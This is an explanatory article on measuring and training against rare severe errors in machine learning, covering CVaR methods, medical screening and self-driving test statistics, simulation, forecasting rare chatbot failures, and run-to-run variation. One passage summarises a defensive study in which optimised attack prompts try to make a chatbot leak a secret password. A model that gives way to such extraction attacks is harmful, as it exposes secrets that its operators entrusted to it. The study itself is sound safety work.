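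They addressed this by choosing a model at random for each case. Suppose a clinic has five models, each right on 90% of cases, and at least four of the five are right on any given case. A single model is wrong on all of its worst 10% of cases, so its CVaR at that level is 1. If the clinic draws one of the five at random for each patient, no patient has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer. CVaR falls to 0.2 if the clinic calculates it from each patient's average error over the draw, but 10% of patients still get a wrong answer.

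This is an improvement if the clinic wants fairness, because no patient is certain to get a wrong answer on account of an unusual scan. It does not reduce the number of wrong answers or make any of them less wrong. In this example the clinic would do better to let the five models vote, because the majority would be right on every case.

The 2021 experiments were an early attempt to lower CVaR by choosing among models at random. The training procedure, a form of boosting, trains one model after another, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. It then chooses how often to use each model so as to minimize CVaR on a separate set of examples, though for one very small dataset the researchers had to reuse the training examples. They tested the procedure on criminal records, photographs of celebrities and two collections of small everyday images, with 50 or 100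 models for each dataset and five repetitions.

For small tail shares, the mixture had a much lower CVaR than a single ordinary model. For large shares, the procedure put almost all the weight on the first, ordinarily trained model, and the mixture performed about the same as the single model. On the everyday images, the mixture's average loss was mostly higher than the single model's, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledged that the gain in the tail came from lower accuracy on most cases. With 30 models, training took three to six times as long. Zhai and colleagues also pointed out that people can exploit a random decision by asking again, for example by resubmitting a credit card application until a model approves it.

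### Training for the tail

Most models learn from small random batches of examples. After each batch, the algorithm changes the model slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. With the minimisation formula for CVaR, only examples with a loss above v affect this change. If the developer trains for the worst 1%, a batch of 100 contains about one such example, and the formula multiplies its effect by 100, so progress becomes slow and erratic.

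Curi and colleagues designed Ada-CVaR to avoid this. It begins by drawing examples with equal probability, as ordinary training does. When the model has a high loss on an example, the method raises the chance of drawing that example again, up to 1/τ times its original chance. The model trains on the drawn examples as usual, without the large multiplier. Curi and colleagues describe this as a game between a sampler that picks difficult examples and a learner that is trained to get them right. The method is equivalent to ordinary training when the worst share is 100%, and to minimizing the maximum loss when it is a single example.

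The effect on graded losses can be large. On a dataset called Cpu, where the model predicts a number, Ada-CVaR cut the CVaR for the worst 1% by more than three quarters, from 9.95 to 2.32, but nearly doubled the mean loss, from 0.30 to 0.58. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how quickly harm grows with the size of the error, which the dataset doesn't show.

On classification tasks, the researchers measured loss by the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This log loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. Their results for Phoneme, a dataset with two classes, averaged over five ways of splitting the data, were:

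| Training method | Accuracy | Mean log loss | CVaR of log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.76 | 0.47 | 2.63 |
| Ada-CVaR | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| CVaR by the minimisation formula | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last method had by far the best CVaR but was useless, because it essentially gave both classes a probability of 50% on every case. A model that does this has a log loss of 0.69 every time, so its tail is no worse than its average. Ada-CVaR kept its accuracy, but its mean loss of 0.64 is also close to 0.69, so it probably gave probabilities near 50% on most cases too.

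The benefit was smaller with larger networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, ordinary training and Ada-CVaR both reached 94% accuracy. Ada-CVaR lowered CVaR only from 2.49 to 2.36, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 over five training runs. Curi and colleagues note that a network that fits every example perfectly has a mean and CVaR of zero, which leaves nothing for tail training to improve. The minimisation formula again gave a lower CVaR, 2.02, but an accuracy of only 59%.

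Curi and colleagues also tested whether CVaR training protects a model when the balance of classes changes. They removed training examples until the common class became the rare one, and left the test data unchanged. On Splice, a two-class dataset, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 93% to 50%, while Ada-CVaR reached 84%. On another dataset, German, both methods reached 48%. Ordinary training did about as well as Ada-CVaR once the researchers rebalanced its training data by repeating examples of the rare class. Rebalancing is easier but requires the developer to know what has changed, so tail training is most useful when the developer doesn't know. Researchers have since used CVaR training for driving models too.

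### What it does to predicted probabilities

Löhr and colleagues prove that the hesitant probabilities follow from the measure itself, not from a defect in one algorithm. A model that gives the true probabilities has the lowest possible average log loss, but it has the lowest possible CVaR only in special cases, such as when every possible loss is below v.

Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of being healthy and a 20% chance of having cancer, and v is 0.5. If the model gives the true probabilities, its loss is 0.22 when the patient is healthy and 1.61 when the patient has cancer. Only the second loss exceeds v, so the model can lower its probability for "healthy" without penalty until the loss for a healthy patient also reaches 0.5, at a probability of about 0.61. This reduces the loss for a patient with cancer to 0.93. The best output for CVaR is therefore 0.61 and 0.39 instead of 0.8 and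 0.2, which raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.59.

The model would output 39% for any patient whose true chance of cancer is below 39%, so a patient with a 1% chance and another with a 35% chance would get the same figure. A doctor who read this as a probability would expect 390 cancers among 1,000 patients like the first, when there would be about ten. If the clinic offers a biopsy above 20%, every patient would be offered one. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the two patients would still have the same output. The doctor also couldn't sensibly adjust the figure for a family history of cancer, since the starting figure is wrong.

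The size of the effect depends on v, which in practice comes from the losses on all patients together. If v is 0.2, for example, only patients whose true chance of being healthy is above about 0.82 would get the shared figure. Even so, a hospital that wants to be cautious should probably leave the probabilities alone and change the decision rule instead, for instance by ordering a biopsy at a lower probability of disease when missing the disease would be serious. The doctor can then still see how likely the disease is, and can disagree with the rule.

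### Hazards that the data barely show

CVaR has another weakness that better training can't fix. If the data contain no example of a disaster, the estimated tail contains none either. Löhr and colleagues address this with credal sets. For each new case, the model gives a set of probability distributions that are plausible given the training data, instead of a single distribution.

The method finds the training cases that the network represents most similarly to the new case and counts their labels, giving closer matches more weight. It then forms a set of all the distributions that explain those labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The set is smaller when there are more close matches. For each possible decision, the method calculates the highest expected loss above v under any distribution in the set, and it chooses the decision with the lowest result.

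A small simulated driving task shows what credal sets add. A car can take a short route across three dangerous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a long detour without danger. The short route earns 20.4 points on average and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, while the detour always earns 14. A planner that maximises expected points takes the short route on nearly every run. A planner that minimises CVaR using the observed crash rate also takes it as long as its data contain no crash, because its estimate of the danger is then zero. The planner with credal sets takes the detour every time. After one safe observation of a square, its set still includes crash probabilities of up to 85%, and after eight, up to 21%.

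The record of no crashes is less impressive than it sounds, because the task was designed so that the detour was always safe. The task also deducts only 8 points for a crash. If the penalty were more than about 32 points, a planner that knew the true probabilities and maximised expected points would also choose the detour. The sets matter before anyone has recorded a crash, because a planner that relies on the observed rate would then take the short route however large the penalty.

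The medical test was a simulated emergency department. Each patient was healthy, had flu or had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model could send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The penalty was 20 for sending a septic patient home and 8 for admitting a healthy one. Some septic patients looked almost healthy, and others had unusual symptoms that appeared in only about six septic patients in the training data.

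Compared with an ordinary model, the credal method reduced CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. The costs already measure harm, so the hospital would accept about a fifth more expected harm in return for less severe worst cases. A risk-neutral hospital should keep the ordinary model unless it thinks its own data are even less complete than the simulated data.

Sending everybody to intensive care would also have given a lower CVaR than the ordinary model's, at 8, but its mean cost would have been about 5.8. Two simpler versions of the cautious rule came close to sending everybody there. One used a single estimated distribution and the other used the range of predictions from ten networks, and both had roughly three times the ordinary model's mean cost. A low CVaR is therefore of little use without the mean cost.

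Adding training data lowered the ordinary model's CVaR almost as much as the new method did. With about 30 unusual septic patients in the training data instead of six, the ordinary model's CVaR fell to 7.4. With the same data, the credal method's CVaR was 6.49, slightly worse than the 6.36 of the version with ten networks. A hospital that can find another two dozen such patients may do better to add their data than to adopt the new method.

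Löhr and colleagues also tested the method on real images of tissue, which they degraded in steps. At every step, its CVaR matched or beat that of rival methods, including Ada-CVaR. Its mean loss was a little worse than theirs on clean images and better on badly degraded ones. However, the method depends on the network representing similar cases similarly, and it does not guarantee that the set contains the true distribution.

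### Other measures of reliability

A developer might hope that a model which is reliable in one respect will be reliable in others, so that the choice of measure matters little. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, found little support for this in July 2023. They evaluated more than 500 models that recognise animals, cancer in medical images or land use in satellite images. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that funded the work, lists the five properties they measured:

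- accuracy on images like those in training
- accuracy on slightly different images, such as those from another hospital's scanner
- the ability to flag images unlike anything in training
- calibration, meaning that about 1% of the images which the model gives a 1% chance of a tumour do contain one
- resistance to images that somebody has altered to fool the model

Almost every change to the data, the network or the training procedure improved only one of these. For example, adding edited copies of the training images raised accuracy on slightly different images but did not clearly improve calibration or the network's ability to flag unfamiliar images. The main exception was pre-training, in which the network first learns a loosely related task from a large collection of images. It raised the overall reliability score by more than 10% but slightly lowered accuracy on images like those in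 training.

None of the five is a tail measure, so the study doesn't show how often the mean and CVaR disagree. But it gives a buyer no reason to assume that a well-calibrated or robust model has a mild tail. The study's models are several years old, but Princeton researchers report a similar split in recent AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. The agents' calibration improved noticeably, but their ability to distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't got worse on some benchmarks. A model can even be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell cases apart at all. For example, a cancer detector could give every woman the average cancer rate of her screening programme.

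## How many cases it takes to measure a rare error

Every tail measure is an estimate from a limited number of test cases, few of which are in the tail. A hospital that runs a detector on 500 cancers and sees no misses can work out how high the miss rate could plausibly be, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

If a detector misses a share p of cancers, and misses are independent, the chance that it misses none of n cancers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if the detector misses none of the n cancers in a test, a true miss rate above 3/n would have made that result less than 5% likely. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound and the shortcut the rule of three.

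A hospital would need to test the model on 3,000 cancers without a miss to get the bound down to 0.1%. A screening programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 exams would have to collect half a million exams to reach that number. The Swiss mammography study had 130 cancers, so even a perfect result would have given a bound of 2.3%.

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the hospital needs about 4,700 cancers to make the same claim. A detector's true miss rate therefore has to be well below the claimed bound for it to have a good chance of passing. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the bound, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 3,000 cancers. For an 80% chance, its true miss rate must be about a thirteenth of the bound.

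The calculation also assumes that errors on different cancers are independent. Suppose the 3,000 cancers come from 30 clinics with 100 each, and the correlation between the errors on two cancers at the same clinic is 0.01. The average over all 3,000 is then about as uncertain as an average over 1,500 independent cancers.

The rule also works in reverse. If a certain kind of scan makes up 1% of a hospital's scans, a random sample needs about 300 scans to have a 95% chance of including at least one of that kind.

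### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars for RAND, an American research organisation. They treated each mile as a trial that either ends in a failure or doesn't. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a failure and C is the confidence level, the number of failure-free miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

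American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With C at 95%, the formula gives 275 million miles, or about 3 divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock therefore treated the figure as a lower limit and also calculated the miles needed for two more realistic tasks.

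| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure a rate like this to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower than this, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

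Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that exists. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, showing this would take 215 billion miles of driving. These figures are optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as fixed and exactly known. The human death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

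"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers can't establish the death rate by test-driving before release. It assumed a fleet of 100 cars driven around the clock, and 2,500 cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in six months. But that would already put a large number of the cars on public roads, and after each software update the developer would have to argue that the earlier miles still count.

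Crash and injury rates take far fewer miles to measure than death rates. They can substitute for death rates if the new cars have the same ratio of minor to fatal crashes as human drivers, which is doubtful for a system that may perform well on average but make rare, severe errors.

### Telling two models apart

A buyer who has to choose between two models needs more cases than one who only wants to bound a single model's miss rate. For miss rates p₁ and p₂, the number of diseased cases per model is roughly

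n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For miss rates of 1 and 2 per 1,000, n is about 23,500 cancers per model. At six cancers per 1,000 exams, each model would need about 3.9 million screening exams, even though one misses twice as many cancers as the other. The comparison would depend on about 24 misses by the better model and 47 by the worse one.

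Running both models on the same cases is much cheaper. The 23,500 cancers then serve for both models, which halves the total. The hospital can save more if the models tend to miss the same cancers, because a cancer that both miss says nothing about which is better. Only cancers that exactly one model misses matter, and the number of cases needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of cases that exactly one model misses) / (p₁ − p₂)²

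If the models' misses are unrelated, that share is about 3 per 1,000 and n is still 23,500. If the worse model misses everything the better one misses, the share is 1 per 1,000 and n falls to about 8,000. Pairing is easy with stored scans but nearly impossible on the road, because two cars never meet exactly the same traffic. This is one reason simulation is attractive.

Rare large errors are also hard to measure with graded losses. In the pedestrian example, model A's large errors made up 1% of cases. On 1,000 test cases, A's CVaR for the worst 5% averages 1.08 with a standard error of 0.31, or 29%, compared with 10% for its mean loss. On 100 test cases, there is a 37% chance that A makes none of its large errors, in which case its CVaR is 0.1 and it looks twice as good as B. A 5th-percentile Dice score from a benchmark of 50 scans is just as unreliable, since it depends on the two or three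 worst scans.

### The best of many is partly lucky

Suppose a developer trains 20 detectors and tests each on 600 cancers. Each detector has the same true rate of severe misses: it misses an aggressive cancer in 1% of all cancer cases. Each should therefore make about six severe misses in the test, but by chance the best of the 20 will make only about two. If the developer chooses that detector and reports its test result, the reported rate will be about a third of the true one. On a new set of 600 cancers, the chosen detector should make about six severe misses.

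Picking the best-scoring detector distorts the count of severe misses more than the count of all misses, because severe misses are rarer. If the same detectors each miss 10% of cancers overall, or 60 out of 600, the best of 20 will show about 46 misses. That is 23% too few, compared with 67% too few for severe misses.

The rule of three is also less reliable when a developer chooses among several models. If 20 detectors each have a true miss rate of 3/n, and their misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one detects all n cancers in a test. To keep that chance at 5% or below, the developer has to use a bound of 6/n, which doubles the number of cases needed to show the same miss rate. Developers usually avoid this problem by choosing the model on one set of cases and measuring it on another, unused set. But when severe errors are rare, many developers will struggle to collect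 enough cases for even one set.

### Collecting rare cases on purpose

The hospital doesn't need 3.9 million exams if it can find 23,500 cancers in archives. Testers call such a collection an enriched test set. They gather far more of the rare cases than chance would supply, measure the miss rate for each kind separately, and then weight each rate by how common that kind is in practice:

overall miss rate = sum over kinds of (share of cancers × miss rate)

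Suppose a tenth of cancers are aggressive. To bound the miss rate for aggressive cancers at 0.1%, a hospital would need 30,000 unselected cancers, from about five million exams. If it could pick out the aggressive ones, it would need only 3,000. If the Swiss study had included 350 cancers from Philips machines instead of 35, and sensitivity on those machines had stayed the same, the 95% interval for that sensitivity would have narrowed from 48–81% to about 61–71%.

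The archived cancers must resemble the ones the clinic's patients will have. This is least certain for the cases that matter most, because an archive contains only cancers that somebody eventually found and recorded. If a kind of cancer is missing from the archive, its term is missing from the sum, and the estimate of the overall miss rate will be too low.

Without the weights, an enriched test can't give a failure rate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a ranking of driving software in simulation, for adding up failures from ordinary, critical and abnormal situations without explaining how their numbers relate to real frequencies. The leaderboard also counts many failures that are not the tested car's fault and leaves out some types of accident that may happen on real roads.

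The National Academies want public test datasets divided into scenarios, each labeled with the severity of harm, but few exist. Developers would check the risk over a range of scenario mixes, so they wouldn't need an exact weight for each scenario.

### Making crashes more common in simulation

Enrichment requires somebody to find the rare cases. In a simulator, testers can create them, then use importance sampling to estimate the crash rate in ordinary driving. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known example for driving.

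They began with recordings of real drivers and built a simulation in which the surrounding cars make each manoeuvre as often as people do. They then trained a neural network to decide when one of those cars should do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the tested car. Dangerous manoeuvres became much more common as a result, and so did crashes. Finally, they multiplied each crash by the ratio between its natural probability and its probability in the altered traffic:

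crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over crashes of P(x)/q(x)

Here x is everything the other cars did on one drive, P(x) is its probability in natural traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic. If real drivers cut in once in 10,000 occasions and simulated drivers do so once in ten, a crash after a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about 1.6 times in ten million natural drives of 400 metres. Measuring that rate to within 30% requires about 30 crashes, or 190 million drives. In the altered traffic, the car crashed on about one drive in 310, and an average of 91,000 drives gave the same precision. The weighted rates from the altered traffic also matched those from the natural simulation for each type of crash, impact speed and near misses.

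The network was hard to train because almost nothing dangerous happens during most of a drive. Feng and colleagues dropped the uneventful moments, more than 99% of the total, and trained it on the rest.

They then put a real car on two test tracks in Michigan and fed its software virtual traffic. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each.

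The paper calls these estimates unbiased, by which it means that they agree with the natural simulation, not with real-world driving. If real drivers do something that the simulated ones never do, P(x) is zero and the estimate leaves out the crashes that result. The study varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so a car that brakes too late in heavy rain would have received the same crash rate as an otherwise identical car that doesn't.

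The estimated crash rate can be too low even within the simulation if the altered traffic rarely produces some of the situations that lead to crashes. In one version of the training, the network made crashes more common, but the estimated rate was below the true simulated rate. Feng and colleagues discovered this because they had also run 234 million natural drives. A developer who adopts the method to save time won't have those drives for comparison.

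### Learning from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and testers can use them to estimate the crash rate through subset simulation. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes this method as splitting a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones. For example, if one drive in 100 leads to a close approach, one close approach in 100 to emergency braking, and one emergency braking in 100 to a crash, the crash rate is one in a million drives. A tester can estimate each step from a few thousand simulated drives.

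Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, can also work with records from real roads. The analyst chooses a measure of danger, such as how close the car came to a pedestrian, and keeps only the encounters beyond some threshold. Under fairly general conditions, the amount y by which these encounters exceed a high threshold roughly follows one family of curves:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

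The analyst fits the curve by estimating the scale σ and the shape ξ from the near misses, then extends it to the point of contact. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a car passes within 1 m of a pedestrian in one encounter out of 1,000. If the shape parameter ξ is zero and the number of these near misses halves with every 20 cm closer, one near miss in 32 would be a collision, or one encounter in 32,000. With the same scale parameter σ, the rate would be one encounter in 14,000 if ξ were 0.2, and one in 370,000 if ξ were −0.2. From 100 near misses, an analyst can estimate ξ only to within about 0.2 either way, so all three collision rates would be consistent with the data.

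The shape of the tail matters just as much in a simulator. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares a bell curve and a power law as descriptions of the random variation in how cars move. Simulated crash rates were consistently too low under the bell curve, which makes extreme behaviour very rare, but agreed with real rates under the power law, which makes it more common.

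Near misses help predict crashes only if both have the same causes. A car that usually brakes a little late will have many near misses before it hits somebody. But one that fails to recognise a person walking a bicycle may pass thousands of other pedestrians at a safe distance and then hit that person at full speed. No curve fitted to its earlier encounters would have predicted the crash.

### Extrapolating from a small test

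AI developers have a similar problem with chatbots, which may answer billions of questions after a test on a few thousand. A chatbot's answers vary at random, so each question has some probability p of getting a harmful answer, even if none appeared in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate the highest p among the questions a chatbot will get in use. They convert each test question's p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten questions with the highest scores. They then plot the logarithm of the share of questions above each score, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of questions expected in use.

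Tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 900 questions to forecast the highest p among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough for a developer to judge whether a failure is likely at all.

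In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (originally titled *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*), Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined when the line gives a wrong forecast. The forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight far beyond the test and the test includes the kinds of question that produce the highest scores in use. With the usual way of fitting the line, random noise tends to make the forecast too high, which is the safer direction. But they point out that a rare kind of failure missing from the test pushes the forecast down. On questions labelled "toxic" that users had sent to a chatbot, the forecast of the highest probability of an offensive opening word was too low for all 11 models they tried.

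If the common questions carry no information about the rare ones, a better formula won't help, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, measure how far the line's predictions are from the worst deployment scores, and train the model to reduce that gap.

In the main experiment, a chatbot had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. It also made the worst leaks far less likely, by about as much as training directly against leaks did.

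Without a safeguard, training could make the model's failures easier to predict by making them more frequent. In one run, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by letting training change a score only when doing so would lower the risk.

However, the training set contained the rare attacks, so the method helps a developer who knows about a kind of failure but can't include it in every small test. It offers little protection against kinds nobody has seen. Neither team worked with medical or driving models. With a cancer detector that scores each image, a developer could similarly measure how close each cancer came to falling below the alarm threshold, but a straight line might not fit those scores.

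Test data can be used to estimate how often hazards of a kind missing from the test will appear. Suppose a developer samples 3,000 drives at random, each with at most one hazard, and sorts the hazards by kind. Suppose also that 30 kinds occur exactly once. If any one of those 30 drives had been left out, its hazard would have been of a kind not seen in the other drives. So about 30 in 3,000 future drives, or 1%, should include a hazard of a new kind. The estimate doesn't measure how severe those hazards are, and it doesn't apply if the roads or the weather change.

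### Checking simulated rates against reality

A simulated crash rate is useful only if it resembles the real one. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, states that accuracy depends on how well the simulated traffic represents natural driving. Researchers have since begun to compare simulators with crash records, but most of these comparisons provide weaker evidence than they appear to.

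*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) says that dangerous events may be less frequent in a simulation built from ordinary driving data than in real traffic. It therefore adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until the mix of crashes matches real statistics, assuming that twice as many mistakes cause twice as many crashes. Because the simulator is adjusted to fit those statistics, the match is not independent evidence that it is accurate. The match also concerns mistakes by human drivers, and a self-driving car may crash for other reasons.

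*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that the proportions of 16 crash types in its simulator, CrashSim, are close to those in real data. But the simulator uses the real proportions as an input, and matching them doesn't show that the total number of crashes is right.

The power-law study has the strongest result of the three, because its simulated rates agreed with real ones without such a correction. It also reproduced the fact that self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers.

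A hospital can check a detector by running it silently alongside its doctors, as the London screening trial did. This soon reveals an excess of false alarms, but missed cancers take much longer to count because many are found only when a woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

A developer who uses a simulator to choose between two versions of a driving system needs it to rank them correctly, not just get the overall crash rate right. If one version causes 20% fewer deaths than the other, confirming this on the road would take at least the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. For deaths, the developer therefore has to trust the simulator or judge by less severe crashes.

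## Differences between training runs of the same model

Testing a trained model on more cases gives a better estimate of its rare large errors. But if the developer trains the same design again on the same data, the new model will make somewhat different errors, and the old estimate may no longer apply.

Training software sets a neural network's starting numbers at random, shuffles the training examples, and often flips or shifts the images at random. A seed is the number that determines all these choices. Reusing the same seed, software and hardware can reproduce a model exactly, but it doesn't show whether that model is typical of those that other seeds would produce.

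Logistic regression, a simple method that predicts a risk from a weighted sum of measurements, has one best fit, and a standard solver finds it every time. A neural network can fit the same data about equally well in a huge number of ways. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) confirmed an earlier finding that even a tiny change to the network's starting values can lead training to a different solution.

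Differences between training runs matter to developers choosing a design or retraining a product, and to readers of published comparisons, but much less to a hospital that has bought one frozen model.

### Luck with the test set

Jordan trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across runs, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To check whether the best runs were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation across runs would be 0.033 points if accuracy were measured on an unlimited supply of similar images.

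Most of the measured spread was therefore due to chance. Whether a run gets one difficult image right is almost independent of whether it gets another right. For example, 36.2% of runs got one image right, 60.7% got another right, and 21.8% got both right, almost exactly the 22.0% expected if the two results were independent. A run that does well on one set of images therefore has no advantage on a different set.

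For a detector with two possible answers, Jordan derived a simple formula for this luck. If all runs are equally good, the error rate is e and the test has n cases, then

variance of the test error over runs ≈ e/(2n)

The formula assumes that among cases that, for example, 30% of runs label "cancer", about 30% are cancers. With an error rate of 10% and 500 test cases, it gives a standard deviation between runs of one percentage point, so the best and worst of 20 equally good runs would typically differ by nearly four points.

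Some training procedures produce real differences between runs. Jordan also trained two sizes of the language model BERT further on a small set of sentence pairs, in 1,000 separate runs each. The larger model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, which Jordan estimated would be 2.08 on unlimited test data. For the smaller model, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Training several times and keeping the best run therefore makes sense for the larger model but achieves little for the smaller one.

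### Do more accurate designs vary more?

If designs with better mean performance also varied more from run to run, a developer would have to choose between average performance and consistency. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, looked for this pattern in 186 experiments, each with 100 runs that differed only in the random seed. The networks either recognised images or forecast electrical transformer temperatures, road traffic or weather. They compared mean and spread in 122 of the experiments, measuring spread as the gap between the best and worst of the 100 runs.

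A trade-off would appear as a negative correlation between a network's average error and its range. In image recognition the correlation was 0.21, which was not statistically significant. In forecasting it was 0.42 and clearly significant, so networks with lower average error also tended to have narrower ranges. Much of the forecasting result may be due to one network, Autoformer, which had the highest average error in all 24 forecasting tasks and the widest range in 23 of them.

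Particular pairs of networks can still conflict. These are the results for three networks on CIFAR-10, where the number in the name is the number of layers:

| Network | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over runs | Range over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 91.19% | 0.22 points | 1.18 points |
| ResNet56 | 92.05% | 0.61 points | 3.19 points |
| ResNet110 | 93.56% | 0.17 points | 1.03 points |

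ResNet56 is more accurate on average than ResNet20, but its accuracy varies more between training runs. ResNet110 has the highest average accuracy and varies least. The trade-off between ResNet20 and ResNet56 is small, because a run two standard deviations below average would score about 90.8% with either network. ResNet20's lower variation therefore helps only in runs worse than that, which a developer would probably notice and discard.

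Some of the measured spread between runs in image recognition probably comes from which images happened to be in the test set. Three ResNets were tested on a dataset with only 420 test images and had error rates of 9% to 10%. For equally good runs at those error rates, Jordan's formula, which is only approximate with more than two classes, gives a standard deviation of a little over one percentage point. The measured standard deviations were 0.93 to 1.03 points. The formula gives a larger spread at higher error rates, so less accurate networks would look less consistent even if their runs were equally good. ResNet56's spread on CIFAR-10 is about three times what the formula gives, so its runs probably differed in quality.

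Longer training made ResNet20 more accurate and more consistent between runs. Its mean accuracy rose from 75.9% after ten passes through the training data to 91.2% after 200, and its range fell from 11.04 points to 1.18. Autoformer got worse on both measures with longer training, and its range tripled between the first pass and the tenth. For each of the four forecasting networks, stopping training when the average error was lowest also gave a range at or near its narrowest.

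Coakley and Gundersen also counted outliers, which they defined as runs that were worse than the middle half of the runs by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. Image recognition averaged 1.0 outliers per experiment and forecasting averaged 2.83. They concluded that forecasting carries a much higher tail risk, but the count doesn't measure how bad the outliers were. In one of the temperature tasks, a simple network called NLinear had six outliers because its results were so close together that even a slightly worse run counted as one. Autoformer had none, yet every NLinear run was more accurate than every Autoformer run.

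These data show no general trade-off between mean performance and spread over runs. None of the tasks involved medicine or driving, but some medical evidence points the same way. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained smaller and larger versions of one network on five types of medical image, 50 times each. On breast ultrasound, the larger version raised mean accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and cut the standard deviation over runs from 3.7 points to 1.4. On retinal scans, mean accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1% and the standard deviation fell from 1.3 points to 0.8. Neither measure changed much on the other three image types.

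Runs with similar mean accuracy can differ in how well they recognise severe cases. *CG-HAF* (2026) describes a system that grades acne from photographs. Over three runs, its accuracy was between 84.9% and 86.3%, but the share of severe cases it recognised ranged from 72% to 81%. Judging by the percentages, the test contained only about 36 severe cases, so the gap is roughly three photographs and could easily be chance.

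### New cameras and other changes

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that ordinary tests can miss important differences between runs. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. Suppose two features of a scan predict a disease equally well at the hospital that supplied the training data. One run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first feature, and another run may produce one that relies mainly on the second. If a new scanner blurs the first feature, only the first model fails.

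D'Amour and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet 50 times. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The runs that did best on the ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on the altered ones.

They also tested two medical systems, training each ten times. The first was built to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models varied more in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones when the images came from a camera type absent from training. The smaller number of those images did not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the models were similarly calibrated on images from the familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on images from the new camera type.

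The second system classified skin conditions. Its accuracy seemed to vary more between runs for two of the skin types. Chance could easily explain this for one of them (p = 0.29), but was a less likely explanation for the other, a fairly dark type (p = 0.03). This evidence is weak because the researchers tested four skin types, and they described the result as exploratory.

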